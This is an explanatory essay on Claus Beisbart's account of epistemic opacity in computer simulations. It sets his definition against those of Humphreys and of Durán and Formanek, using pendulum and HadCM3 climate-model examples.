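# Claus Beisbart on the opacity of computer simulations and machine learning

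## How computer simulations came to be called opaque, 2004 to 2018

Computer simulations let scientists study climates, galaxies and epidemics, on which they can run few or no experiments. Scientists and philosophers often call these simulations opaque, meaning roughly that people can see what goes into the computer and what comes out but have trouble following what happens in between. Claus Beisbart, a philosopher at the University of Bern, asked what the word should mean in *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021). He judged the leading definitions too narrow and proposed his own. The leading definitions are based on the work of Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a philosopher of science at the University of Virginia, whose wording later authors adopted and tried to make more precise.

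### What a simulation delivers

A computer simulation, as Beisbart uses the term, is a method in which a computer traces how a system changes over time by approximately solving the equations of a model. The system may be real or imaginary. For a small example, Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, took a piece of gum that hangs from the ceiling on a thread. Gravity pulls it down, friction slows it and somebody keeps pushing it. The model treats the gum as a pendulum with angle φ and angular velocity V, and its angular acceleration at time t is

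f(φ, V, t) = −(g/l) sin φ − (γ/m) V + (f₀/ml) cos ωt

The first term stands for gravity (g is the strength of the gravitational field, l the length of the thread), the second for friction (γ is a constant, m the mass) and the third for the pushing, with strength f₀ and rhythm ω. For some values of these constants the equation has no solution that a mathematician could write down as a formula. The computer therefore cuts time into short steps of length Δt and works out each new state from the one before. In the simplest recipe, the Euler method, it does so with two sums:

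φ(new) = φ(old) + Δt × V(old)

V(new) = V(old) + Δt × f(φ(old), V(old), t(old))

Anyone with a pocket calculator can do one round of this calculation, but simulating ten seconds of motion in steps of a thousandth of a second takes ten thousand rounds.

HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office, also advances step by step, but on a much larger scale. Its atmosphere and ocean components exchange information once per simulated day. In 2000 the climate scientists Gregory and Lowe reported that in HadCM3 the global-average sea level rises by 0.44 m from 1990 to 2100. Beisbart uses this figure to distinguish a simulation's output, outcome and result. The output is the data that the computer produces, here the number 0.44, perhaps with a unit. The outcome is the same number read as a description of the model, namely that the sea level in HadCM3 rises by 0.44 m. The result is what scientists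 conclude from the simulation, for instance that in the real world a certain emissions scenario leads to a rise of about 0.44 m. A scientist who trusts the computation but doubts that HadCM3 is enough like the Earth may accept the outcome and reject the result.

Practitioners use "verification" to mean showing that a simulation solves the equations of its model correctly, or closely enough, and "validation" to mean showing that the model and its results fit the real system closely enough for the purpose at hand.

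### Humphreys' definitions

The philosophical discussion took off with a passage in *Extending Ourselves* (Humphreys 2004), which Beisbart takes as his starting point. Humphreys called the relation between the first and last states of many simulations "epistemically opaque" because nobody can directly inspect and check most of the steps between them. Later authors quote the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if, at t, X fails to know at least one of "the epistemically relevant elements of the process".

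One unknown element is enough to make a process opaque in this sense. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes that the workings of a home computer or the binding of a book are opaque to many people at many times. Because this notion covers so much, Humphreys added a stronger one. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. A course could teach someone how books are bound, but no course could enable her to go through every computation behind the 0.44 m.

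Humphreys used the stronger notion to argue that simulations raise new philosophical problems. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few if any such problems, because whether the model is good is an old question and whether the computer has solved the equations is a question for mathematicians. Humphreys replied that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Philosophers from Locke to Quine had assumed that people do science and can follow it. Before the 1940s, Humphreys argued, theorists could not automate the steps from a theory to its applications so thoroughly that some steps became inaccessible to everyone. Now they can, and they face what he called the anthropocentric predicament, in which humans must understand and evaluate methods that exceed their abilities.

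Large computations are older than electronic computers. The 2026 blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes the teams of human computers who produced giant mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each of them needed to understand only their own step, but a master mathematician could in principle check the whole computation. Humphreys claims that no person or group can do this with electronic computers, because the computations are too fast and too complex.

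Humphreys thought philosophers relied too readily on what is possible "in principle", and he counted the shift to what people can do in practice among the four new issues that simulations raise. The other three are opacity, how computational representations apply to real systems, and the fact that a simulation is a process that takes time. He also made two concessions that weaken the definition somewhat. The first is that opacity depends partly on the state of mathematics, since it would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a computer. The second is that one reader of a proof may regard a step as relevant while another finds it too trivial to count. He wrote that what makes an element relevant depends on the kind of process, but he did not elaborate.

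### From elements to steps of an argument

Beisbart's 2012 work contains one way of filling that gap, although he wrote it to explain how scientists can learn something new about the world from a simulation when they have not observed the thing they are simulating. He answered that simulations are arguments, and split this into two claims modelled on John Norton's account of thought experiments. The reconstruction thesis is that one can restate any simulation as an argument with the same power to justify its conclusion. The practice thesis is that running the simulation amounts to carrying out that argument.

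When the pendulum simulation is restated as an argument, two premises give the initial angle and the initial velocity, and two more give the update rules. The conclusion, which follows deductively, lists the angles and velocities at all later times. But real computers round numbers, so a machine that adds 10¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ may return 10¹⁰. The printed values then differ from those the premises imply, so Beisbart weakened the conclusion to the claim that the angles and velocities take *approximately* the printed values.

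The practice thesis is harder to believe, since neither the scientist nor the machine seems to reason through ten thousand premises. Beisbart defended it using the extended mind hypothesis, which holds that a person and a tool can form a single thinking system, so the scientist and computer do the reasoning together. Readers who reject that hypothesis can still accept the reconstruction thesis, which is all that the later debate about opacity requires.

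The view has two limits that bear on opacity. The argument contains no reasons for believing its own premises, so it does not cover validation. And a scientist who has only the printout does not yet know that the computer went through the right argument. In a 2017 chapter, Beisbart therefore added that knowledge from simulation requires reasons to believe that the right sort of inference took place. Verification serves to provide these reasons.

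Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, cited the 2012 paper when they rebuilt Humphreys' definition, though they did not require the argument to be deductive or written out in a formal logic. The first of their two substitutions concerns "elements". They reasoned that a process with epistemically relevant elements must be a justification, not just a sequence of events, and that its elements are the steps from premises to conclusion. A process is then opaque to X if X does not know all the steps.

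The second substitution concerns "know". A person can fail to know the steps in two ways. She may have no access to them, because the machine generates and discards them too quickly or because her memory is too small. Or she may have them all in front of her and still be unable to check them against the rules. Durán and Formanek call a justification "surveyable" if it is finite in length and can be checked in finite time. In their final definition, a process is epistemically opaque to X at t just in case X then lacks access to all the steps of the justification and cannot survey them all.

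The definition is loosely worded. Taken literally, the "and" makes a process opaque only when access and surveying both fail, but the reasoning leading up to it treats either failure as enough. Every program that eventually halts also runs through a finite number of steps in a finite time, so finiteness alone can't separate opaque programs from the rest. For that, the definition needs a remark that Durán and Formanek add in passing, that how many steps or how much time is too much depends on the agent.

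Their easy case is a program that prints "hello world". Someone who knows the processor's basic logic circuits and the rest of the hardware, and who writes this program directly in machine code, can justify every step of its execution. The program is therefore not opaque to her. If she already understands how a half-adder (a circuit that adds two binary digits) works, she can treat its result as one justified step without going back to the basic circuits each time. For a longer program of the same kind, the justification would take too long.

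The idea of surveyability comes from a dispute about mathematics. Wilson (2016) recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that in 1852 somebody asked the London mathematician Augustus De Morgan whether four colours suffice to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. More than a century later, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that they do, with substantial help from a computer. The computer showed that each of more than 1,000 configurations of regions is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. Nobody could do that by hand in a reasonable time. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that the proof was not surveyable, meaning that mathematicians could not definitively check it by hand. Paul Teller objected in 1980 that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations, with a computer. Beisbart notes that one could make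 the same argument about simulations. If checking with a machine counts as checking, much of the opacity that Durán and Formanek describe goes away.

To define essential opacity, Durán and Formanek had to decide what "impossible" means. Logical impossibility is too demanding, because the idea of a person surveying a trillion steps contains no contradiction. They settled on a common-sense reading, in which something is impossible if a person with finite time, space and mental capacities cannot do it. On this reading, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. If justified belief requires surveying the justification, scientists seem to have no right to believe the results of their simulations.

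### Better software, or reliable processes?

Julian Newman, of Birkbeck College in London, blamed opacity on bad programming rather than human limits in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* (2015). Modellers in a hurry write kludges, pieces of code that work but that nobody properly understands. These later lead to errors and extra maintenance, a burden that software engineers call technical debt. Well-designed software consists of modules with clean boundaries, so that people can find and correct mistakes locally. Newman cited a study of one large, long-lived system in which defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects within one component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release.

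Durán and Formanek answered that good engineering itself creates opacity. Programmers deliberately hide lower-level details from people working at a higher level, who may then be unable to relate a program to what physically happens in the machine. This is true, but it does not quite answer Newman. He grants that nobody can check every possible path through a large program, but says nobody has to if the design is good. All three agree about what people cannot do but disagree about whether that inability should be called opacity. Newman's evidence also shows only that modular code is easier to repair, not that a climate model could be transparent.

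Durán and Formanek's own solution was to drop the demand for surveying. They adapted process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Their version, computational reliabilism, holds that if a scientist believes something about the results because a reliable simulation yielded it, her belief is justified, even though she cannot check the steps. Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek do require reasons to think it is, since otherwise it would be hard to see why scientists spend so much effort on testing. They name four sources of such reasons.

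Verification and validation are the strongest, in their view, because they rest on mathematics and measurement. To verify a simulation, scientists compare it with cases that have known exact solutions, or refine the grid of time steps and locations and check whether the results converge. To validate it, they compare its results with observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Winsberg objects that the two are hard to separate in practice. Modellers sometimes choose their equations partly to cancel the errors of the computing method, and then neither the equations nor the solution can pass a test alone.

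The second source is robustness analysis, in which scientists build several different models and look for what they have in common. Durán and Formanek cite an epidemiological study in which Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared a simulation of Italy's individual inhabitants with one that divided the population into connected regional groups. The two gave similar peak times for an epidemic. The share of people affected was 5 to 10% larger in the second, and the researchers could trace the difference to its assumption that people mix evenly. This agreement on timing is good evidence that the result does not depend on a quirk of one model, but weaker evidence that it is correct, since two models can share a mistake.

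The third source is a record of earlier successes and failures. Modelling techniques that have worked before have some credibility, at least within the same field. The fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek call rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. Yet they also say that in climate science, where data are too scarce for much validation, the justification comes largely from experts. Scientists must therefore rely most on one of the weaker sources for a projection like the 0.44 m.

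Each source must be reliable, and so must whatever is used to justify relying on it. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. John Symons and Jack Horner raised a further difficulty in a 2014 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an objection to computational reliabilism. Software branches at every conditional instruction, and its errors are not randomly distributed, so the usual statistical methods cannot show from a sample of good runs that the remaining runs are good too. Only testing every path would show that, and this is not feasible for typical scientific software. Durán and Formanek had cited the same paper in support of their own view, for its claim that people can trust software they cannot test exhaustively.

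## Beisbart's objections to the earlier definitions, 2021

Beisbart agrees with Humphreys that a simulation can contain more computations than anyone could know one by one. He objects that Humphreys' definition does not settle when a simulation is opaque, because it leaves unclear what it takes to "know" an element and which elements are "epistemically relevant".

### Which elements, and what about them?

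Whether a simulation is opaque to someone depends on the kind of knowledge required, which Humphreys did not specify. In the pendulum simulation with its ten thousand rounds, someone could know that round 4,000 takes place, what it is for, which numbers go in and come out, or that the numbers coming out are correct. Anyone who has read the program knows that all the rounds take place, but would need weeks with a pocket calculator to know that all the results are correct.

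Humphreys wrote that the relevance of an element depends on the kind of process. Beisbart answers that the kind of process does not by itself make anything relevant to knowledge, because people investigate the same process for different purposes, and what is relevant depends on the purpose. One could instead let relevance depend on the purposes of the person X in the definition. But then no elements would be relevant for a user of HadCM3 who wants only the number 0.44 and has no project that requires knowing any of the computations, so the model would count as not opaque to her just because she does not care how it works.

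That consequence is absurd, but Humphreys did not hold the view that leads to it. In his example of the proof, a step was irrelevant only to a reader who found it trivial, and being bored by a hard step does not make it trivial. But his version has a different problem. Each addition in a climate model is trivial to anyone who can add. If trivial steps are irrelevant, none of the additions is relevant, and the simulation is not opaque.

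Beisbart reaches a similar result by asking how large the elements are. One can describe a run as a single computation that solves some equations, as a series of computations that each yield the state at one time, as all the calls of functions built into the programming language, or in even finer detail. If the elements are large, such as the pendulum's state at each full second, they are clearly relevant, but a scientist can read all ten states off the output, so the simulation is not opaque to her. If the elements are single additions and multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Humphreys noted that philosophers dispute whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it. If she need not, Beisbart argues, many details of a simulation may be irrelevant too. So with either choice of elements, simulations may fail to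 count as opaque, although Humphreys designed the definition with them in mind.

The case of large elements depends on a weak reading of "know". From the output, the scientist learns what the ten states are, but not whether the computer calculated them correctly. To check even one of them, she would have to go through the thousand rounds leading up to it. Humphreys' remark that no human can "examine and justify every element" suggests that he meant this more demanding kind of knowledge. The case of small elements is also doubtful. One wrong addition can make an outcome wrong, so every addition matters to someone who wants to prove the outcome correct. The dilemma therefore shows that the definition is incomplete rather than wrong, because it does not say what the knowledge is for. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still suggests clarifying the "epistemically relevant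 elements" as a possible way forward.

### What Durán and Formanek repaired

Beisbart credits Durán and Formanek with filling this gap, since they replaced knowing the elements with checking the steps of a justification. In his condensed version of their definition, a process of justification is opaque if and only if its correctness "cannot be checked by hand". The dilemma then disappears because the size of the elements makes no difference. A run treated as one step is too hard to check by hand, and a run divided into billions of steps has too many to check.

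Beisbart adds that such a check would show only that the sea level rises by 0.44 m if the model's equations and initial conditions hold, not that they hold for the Earth. Some simulations don't describe a real system. For example, a physicist may simulate particles that attract each other by a modified law of gravity to see how such a world would behave. A general account of opacity therefore can't require simulations to justify claims about the real world. Beisbart concludes in a footnote that Durán and Formanek were wrong to treat validation as a solution to opacity. Even a very close match between HadCM3 and the measured climate would bring nobody closer to having checked the model's computations.

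Beisbart is right about opacity as Durán and Formanek define it. But they offered validation as a reason for trust, and did not claim that it makes the steps checkable. Scientists who want to believe a claim about the real sea level need validation regardless of what happened inside the computer.

Beisbart has two further objections to their version. The first is that if opacity means that nobody can check by hand whether the computer has solved the equations correctly, it is the same as the familiar difficulty of verification. This objection is fairly mild, since a definition may pick out something familiar. It has more force against Humphreys, who had presented opacity as one of the new philosophical issues that simulations raise.

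His more serious objection is that the definition builds one cause of opacity into the concept. In everyday English, something is opaque if it is difficult to see through or understand. Humphreys, and later Durán and Formanek, added a particular source of that difficulty, the large number of unchecked steps. Beisbart thinks it worthwhile to look for such sources, but a definition by cause makes sense only if there is a single cause, and he thinks there are several. A scientist may know a great deal about a simulation and still not understand it. Her difficulty may also come from the physics of the hardware rather than from the arithmetic.

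He has since become more flexible on this point. *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) treats the difficulties researchers have with machine learning models (mathematical functions whose parameters a computer has set from data) as symptoms, and Humphreys' opacity as a possible diagnosis. Beisbart finds it to be one partial cause among others, in line with his 2021 objection. But he now allows the word "opacity" to be used either for all these difficulties together or for one specific problem that does much to explain them. If the second use is acceptable, a definition is not mistaken merely because it names one cause.

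### Susan, who has checked everything

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan to show that opacity involves more than unchecked steps. Susan knows all the relevant details of the huge number of computations in a simulation, and she has checked the simulation as a justification for its results. The simulation is therefore not opaque to her under the earlier definitions. Beisbart argues that she may still not understand how the computations are connected, and may be unable to say what would have happened if one of them had gone wrong.

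In Beisbart's example of a connection, a variable v is greater than 1 at some step, perhaps because one step earlier v was greater than 0.8 and two other variables were each greater than 0.1. Susan has checked every step and knows all these facts. Beisbart argues that it does not follow that she knows the earlier facts were the reason for the later one.

It is hard to see how Susan could have missed this. Beisbart's numbers fit a rule that adds the three variables to get the new v, since 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1. Suppose that v is now 1.4 and that the earlier values were 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. Susan checks the step by adding these three numbers, and in doing so she must see where the 1.4 comes from. If she instead compared the 1.4 with a second computer's printout, she would be checking a number and not a step of an argument. She may not have noticed that any values above 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would have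 been enough, but that fact concerns values the variables did not take, so it belongs with the question of what would have happened otherwise.

Beisbart's point is more convincing for steps that lie far apart. Susan could check all ten thousand rounds of the pendulum simulation one at a time and still have no idea why the swings become wider after the sixth second. Similarly, someone can follow every line of a mathematical proof without seeing why the theorem holds. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, use Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can verify it step by step according to the rules, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp that the steps are sufficient to prove the theorem. Susan has surveyed the simulation locally. She may lack something closer to global surveyability but more demanding,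 since she can know that the steps are sufficient and still not see why the swings widen.

Susan's checks all concern the run that actually took place, so she cannot use them to work out what the final angle would have been if round 4,000 had returned a velocity that was too large by 0.01. Beisbart says that she would need a further ability to do this, such as being able to calculate the new results or to anticipate them from close knowledge of the model.

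With the Euler method, though, Susan can already calculate them. Checking a round means doing it again, and someone who can do that ten thousand times can also start from the wrong velocity and work through the remaining six thousand rounds. She would have to start again for each new question, but she could answer it. For other methods, checking may be easier than calculating, just as it is easier to confirm that a number solves an equation than to find the number. Susan might then be able to check a simulation without being able to recalculate it. So the thought experiment shows that someone can check a simulation without knowing what would have happened otherwise, but not that such a person would always be unable to find out. If Susan can find out only by long recalculation, whether she understands the simulation depends on what understanding requires.

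### Ordinary language and the Game of Life

A defender of the earlier definitions could accept all this and reply that the everyday meaning of "opaque" does not matter, because philosophers of simulation want to know what simulations can do and where they can go wrong. Beisbart agrees that he is not analysing English usage. He takes Humphreys and the others to be giving an explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one, and Beisbart asks why a concept that does not meet this requirement should be called "opacity".

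He also warns that people who give an everyday word a narrow technical sense tend to slip back into its everyday sense. His example is Cyrille Imbert, who in 2017 listed a kind of opacity that arises when experts from different fields run a simulation together. It arises because expertise in one field is not enough to understand the whole, and it has little to do with the number of computations.

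Imbert is a weak example, because he listed Humphreys' notion of opacity as only one of several. Humphreys is a better example, because just after defining opacity as a lack of knowledge, he wrote of people's inability "to know and understand the details" of a computation. But Carnap also wanted explications to be exact, fruitful and simple, so closeness to English is not enough to settle the matter. Durán and Formanek's notion is more exact than the dictionary's, and anyone worried about confusion could keep the notion and call it "unsurveyability".

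Humphreys later moved towards the everyday meaning in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (2017), an essay he wrote with Rafael Alvarado. They count a representation as opaque if it does not show a system's states in a way "open to explicit scrutiny, analysis, interpretation, and understanding by humans", or if the rules that lead from one state to the next are not open in this way. The essay does not mention computer simulations, and Beisbart argues that the definition does not suit them because a simulation involves several layers of representation and it is unclear which one the definition should apply to.

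He also gives John Conway's Game of Life as a counterexample. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Anyone can understand these states and rules, so the representation is not opaque by the 2017 definition. Yet Beisbart finds simulations of the game opaque, because it is very hard to understand how their outcomes arise.

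The example also bears on Durán and Formanek's definition, although Beisbart does not use it that way. Humphreys mentioned in a 2009 footnote that people played the first versions of the game by hand. A person can therefore survey all of a short game, so it is not opaque to her in Durán and Formanek's sense. If she goes through every move and still finds the final pattern puzzling, she is in much the same position as Susan. But Beisbart says himself that his verdict on the game rests on intuition, and a critic could answer that the list of moves is all the explanation a short game has.

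### Was the critique fair?

Durán and Formanek asked whether a given agent can check the steps in finite time, and did not use the phrase "by hand". Beisbart takes it from his reading of Tymoczko, whose usage varied. Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes meant taking in a proof at a glance, sometimes verifying it step by step and sometimes doing the calculations manually.

Beisbart's paraphrase usually makes little difference, since no human with limited time and memory can check a climate model by hand. But it removes the reference to a particular person, which Durán and Formanek needed for their example of a programmer who already understands the half-adder. Beisbart drops this reference because philosophers often call simulations opaque without saying to whom, and he suggests that they mean opaque to a human being, or to a scientist with average abilities. The paraphrase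 also rules out checking by computer, which Teller had accepted for the four-colour theorem.

Beisbart's paraphrase also leaves out time. A 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber defines "Humphreys opacity" as the inability to follow the steps "in a timely manner". If someone needs a month to check tomorrow's weather forecast by hand, the forecast is opaque under the blog's definition but not under Beisbart's paraphrase.

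The difference in aims matters more. Durán and Formanek started from a sceptical worry, which they illustrated with the natural numbers. Nobody can go through all of these numbers, yet mathematicians prove statements about all of them by methods such as mathematical induction. Durán and Formanek wanted to know what similarly entitles scientists to believe the results of computations that nobody can go through. They therefore needed a notion of unchecked steps rather than missing understanding, because people can be justified in trusting a pocket calculator without understanding how it arrives at a square root. The objection that the definitions are too narrow thus applies better to Humphreys. He had asked how humans can "understand and evaluate" methods that exceed their abilities, but his definition mentions only knowledge.

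However, trust and understanding are not entirely separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramón Alvarado (a different person from Humphreys' co-author) argued in 2025 that the opacity of technical devices matters most when people are trying to find out how a device fails. They may need to know, for example, how one faulty computation would affect an outcome. If a scientist discovers a bug in a climate model and cannot answer that question, she does not know whether she can still rely on the 0.44 m figure.

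## Beisbart's own definition of opacity, 2021

Beisbart builds his own definition on the everyday sense of "opaque". He treats opacity as a disposition to resist epistemic access by humans, where "epistemic access" covers both knowledge and understanding. A disposition can exist without showing itself, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

Beisbart rejects two simpler definitions. Humphreys had defined opacity as a lack of knowledge, but a scientist may know nothing about a simulation only because she has never looked at it. If nothing prevents her from finding out, the simulation is not opaque. The second definition equates opacity with the impossibility of access, as in Humphreys' essential opacity. Nobody could ever overcome opacity in this sense, and Beisbart wants to leave room for scientists who come to understand their simulations with effort.

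### From the goal of a simulation to the question "why?"

Every simulation contains details that are hard to know and that nobody needs to know, so a definition of opacity has to say which elements are relevant. Beisbart had criticised Humphreys for not settling this. He ties relevance to the simulation's primary goal, the most immediate purpose for which anyone runs it as a whole, which is to learn how the model develops from certain initial conditions. He leaves out further goals, such as improving the model, because they vary. He writes the outcome of the simulation as a proposition p, for instance that the sea level in HadCM3 rises by 0.44 m. Only knowledge and understanding that concern the question "why p?" then matter for opacity.

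This deals with the indifferent user of HadCM3, since the primary goal does not depend on what she cares about. The last step is less secure, because someone who wants to learn that p has reached her goal when she reads 0.44 off the screen, and she can stop there. Beisbart calls "why p?" a natural question. At the end of the paper he gives a better reason, noting that scientists who understand why an outcome arose can locate bugs more easily and may be able to apply their understanding to the real system. But these are further goals, of the kind he had left out.

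### Three explanations of 0.44 m

To know why p is to know an explanation of p, and Beisbart distinguishes three, depending on how one describes the simulation.

The physical explanation starts with the initial state of the hardware and applies the laws of physics, such as Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, to derive its final state. Someone then has to translate this state into a statement about the model's sea level. The computational explanation starts with the numbers in the computer's memory and follows the algorithm to the final numbers, which also need translating. It assumes that the hardware does not fail. The third explanation stays within the model. It starts with the initial state of the model's atmosphere and ocean and applies the model's own dynamics, assuming that the computer traces the model as intended.

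Beisbart argues that no human can know the first two explanations, because the outcome depends on tiny physical details of the machine and the computations are too complicated. For the explanation within the model, a scientist has to know only the initial state, the dynamics, and that the simulation solves the equations closely enough. He considers the initial state and the dynamics easy to know. Verifying that the solution is close enough is difficult, but scientists can often make a strong enough case for it. The scientist can see from the output that all this leads to 0.44 m. She does not have to derive the result herself, and she may have learned the explanation from somebody else. Beisbart concludes that it is not too difficult to know why p.

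The initial state and dynamics of HadCM3 are not so easy to know. According to *HadCM3 Workflow*, a guide from the Bristol climate research group BRIDGE, the scientific code runs to about 500,000 lines of Fortran, and the atmosphere has 96 by 73 grid points on 19 levels, or 133,152 points that all need initial values. A scientist has these values in a file and knows roughly what the code does. If that counts as knowing the initial state and the dynamics, it is hard to see why having the program and its input file does not also count as knowing the computational explanation. Beisbart seems to apply a stricter standard to the computer than to the model. This does not undermine his conclusion, because a looser standard would make knowledge even easier, and he thinks the real difficulty is understanding.

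It does show how uninformative the third explanation can be. "The model started in this state, it obeys these equations and the computer solved them" would apply equally if the outcome had been 0.32 m, or if the question had been about rainfall in Peru. A scientist who can add nothing to this knows very little about why the figure is 0.44.

### What would have given 0.32 m?

For understanding, Beisbart turns to the philosopher Alison Hills. In a 2016 paper she argued that a person who understands why p must grasp how p is related to its explanation, q. Such a person has six abilities:

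1. She can follow someone else's explanation of why p.
2. She can explain why p in her own words.
3. From q, she can conclude that p.
4. From q*, which is similar to q but not the same, she can conclude that p*, the corresponding variation of p.
5. Given p, she can supply the right explanation q.
6. Given p*, she can supply the right explanation q*.

Beisbart considers four of these abilities uninteresting here, because anyone who knows why p and can use that knowledge will have them. His argument depends on the fourth and the sixth, which require a scientist to reason about cases the simulation did not cover.

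For the fourth ability, suppose climate scientists change the cloud scheme, the part of HadCM3 that represents clouds. To work out within the model how much the sea level would then rise, a scientist would have to solve the model's equations, which have no solution in the form of a formula. She could try to approximate a solution, but the individual steps would be too difficult or there would be too many of them. Following the computations would be just as hard for the same reason, and the processes in the hardware are too complicated to follow. She would face similar trouble if the change concerned the initial conditions or an error in the computation.

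The sixth ability is to reason in the opposite direction. The scientist is told that the sea level rises by 0.32 m instead of 0.44 m and has to infer what change to the cloud scheme or the initial conditions would produce this result. There may be no single right answer, since quite different changes could lead to the same figure.

Scientists have little of either ability, so they have great difficulty understanding why p, and Beisbart concludes that simulations are opaque. They are opaque partly because of the number of computations, which Humphreys stressed. But a simulation with any number of computations would not be opaque to a scientist who could reliably draw the inferences by thinking about the model alone.

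### The definition and its terms

Beisbart calls an application of a method opaque to the extent that average scientists in the default setting find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. He calls a method opaque to the extent that its typical applications are opaque.

In Beisbart's default setting, scientists have built an experiment or programmed a simulation and applied it for the first time. They know the variables, the model and the details of the program. If even they struggle to understand the outcome, laypeople will too. Beisbart excludes scientists who have already greatly improved their understanding, perhaps by running the program many times. The degree of opacity is how difficult it is to gain both knowledge and understanding. He requires both because several philosophers, including Hills, think that a person can understand why something is so without knowing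 why.

"Typical" excludes special cases. For example, a pendulum that starts at rest at its lowest point stays there if nobody pushes it, and everyone can see why. This case is a single point among all the possible starting angles and velocities, so it has measure zero, meaning it takes up no share of the range. Such an easy case does not make the method less opaque.

Understanding comes in degrees, since someone may be able to draw some of the required inferences and not others. Opacity therefore comes in degrees too, and calling a method simply "opaque" means that its opacity exceeds some standard set by the context. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, reaches a similar view while keeping Humphreys' definition. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or become less opaque to someone over time, depending on how many of the relevant elements they know.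 If a process is essentially opaque in Humphreys' sense, human nature limits how far learning can reduce its opacity.

San Pedro's example is a pendulum without friction or pushing. For small swings sin φ is nearly equal to φ, and the equation of motion then has an exact solution. A pendulum released from the angle φ₀ follows

φ(t) = φ₀ cos(√(g/l) t)

San Pedro argues that this simplification, which draws on expert knowledge, removes the opacity altogether. The formula also provides the two abilities that Beisbart finds missing in climate science. One full swing takes 2π√(l/g), so making the thread four times as long doubles the time, and to halve the time, one must cut the thread to a quarter of its length. San Pedro has to answer the objection that solving a formula is no longer a computer simulation. Beisbart avoids that dispute by using two clauses. A program for pendulums of all kinds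 may be opaque as a method, but the outcome of running it on a case with a known formula is fairly easy to understand.

San Pedro and Beisbart also differ about whose difficulty counts. On San Pedro's account, a process becomes less opaque to a scientist as she learns more, but on Beisbart's its opacity stays the same, because he defines it by reference to average scientists at the start. Neither offers a scale, so comparisons between methods remain a matter of judgement.

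### What the definition is supposed to improve

Beisbart claims that his definition has several advantages over Durán and Formanek's. It covers more of what worries people about simulations, including the case of Susan, who has checked every step and may still not understand the outcome. It also allows opacity to have several sources and is closer to ordinary usage. He quotes Di Paolo and colleagues, who wrote in 2000 that in simulations "it is not immediately obvious what is going on or why".

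He also counts it as an advantage that the definition applies to every method. Durán and Formanek's definition applies only to justifications, and an experiment does not justify its outcome. But this wide scope causes a problem, because the definition does not separate difficulties with a method from difficulties with the thing under study. If a doctor finds that a patient's temperature is 39.5 °C and does not know why, the outcome is hard to understand. By the first clause, this use of the thermometer is then opaque, although there is nothing mysterious about the thermometer. The problem matters less for simulations, because the model is both the thing under study and part of the method.

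### Running the program again

Climate scientists can find out what a different cloud scheme would do by changing the program and running it again. Beisbart knows that they do this kind of thing all the time. They start the same model from slightly different initial conditions, and Gregory and Lowe themselves compared two versions of the Hadley Centre's model. If climate scientists can answer what-if questions this way, they seem to have the abilities that understanding requires.

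Beisbart replies that this takes too much computing time. He cites about 4 hours of processor time for one simulated month of a low-resolution version of HadCM3. He does not multiply this out, but at that rate the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 5,280 hours, or 220 days, on one such processor. A scientist cannot draw the inference without the computing time, and even with it she has to wait. Beisbart needs to claim only that the inference is difficult, not that it is impossible.

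The figure of 4 hours comes from *FAMOUS, faster* (Hanappe, Beurivé and colleagues, 2011), a study of the CELL processor, an unusual chip best known from the PlayStation 3 game console, and it is for the chip's main core alone. The full HadCM3 would have taken even longer on it, since the low-resolution version was meant to be possibly ten times faster (Jones, 2002, *Constructing a FAMOUS ocean model*). But BRIDGE, which chose this old model because it is fast enough for long simulations and for many runs with altered assumptions, now runs the full version at 100 simulated years per day on 28 processor cores. The 110 years therefore take little more than a day, and a wait of that length hardly makes an inference difficult.

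So the reply that appeals to running time gets weaker as computers get faster. Hanappe and colleagues made the low-resolution model run more than twice as fast by rewriting part of its code, and its output stayed identical, bit for bit. If running time contributes to opacity, their work made the simulation less opaque, which is odd because nobody had learned anything new about the model. In a passage quoted in the talk *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, Humphreys imagined achieving transparency the opposite way, by slowing a computation down until a human could examine each step.

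One of Beisbart's own examples suggests a better reply. In 2007 Matthew Collins and colleagues varied several parameters of a Hadley Centre model, including one for how substances spread in the ocean, and found only small changes in global temperature and in how efficiently the ocean takes up heat. They wrote that the next stage would be "to understand why". They had the answers to their what-if questions but still did not think they understood. This supports Beisbart's view that rerunning a simulation does not remove its opacity, but it counts against equating understanding with the ability to answer what-if questions, at least if a machine may supply the answers.

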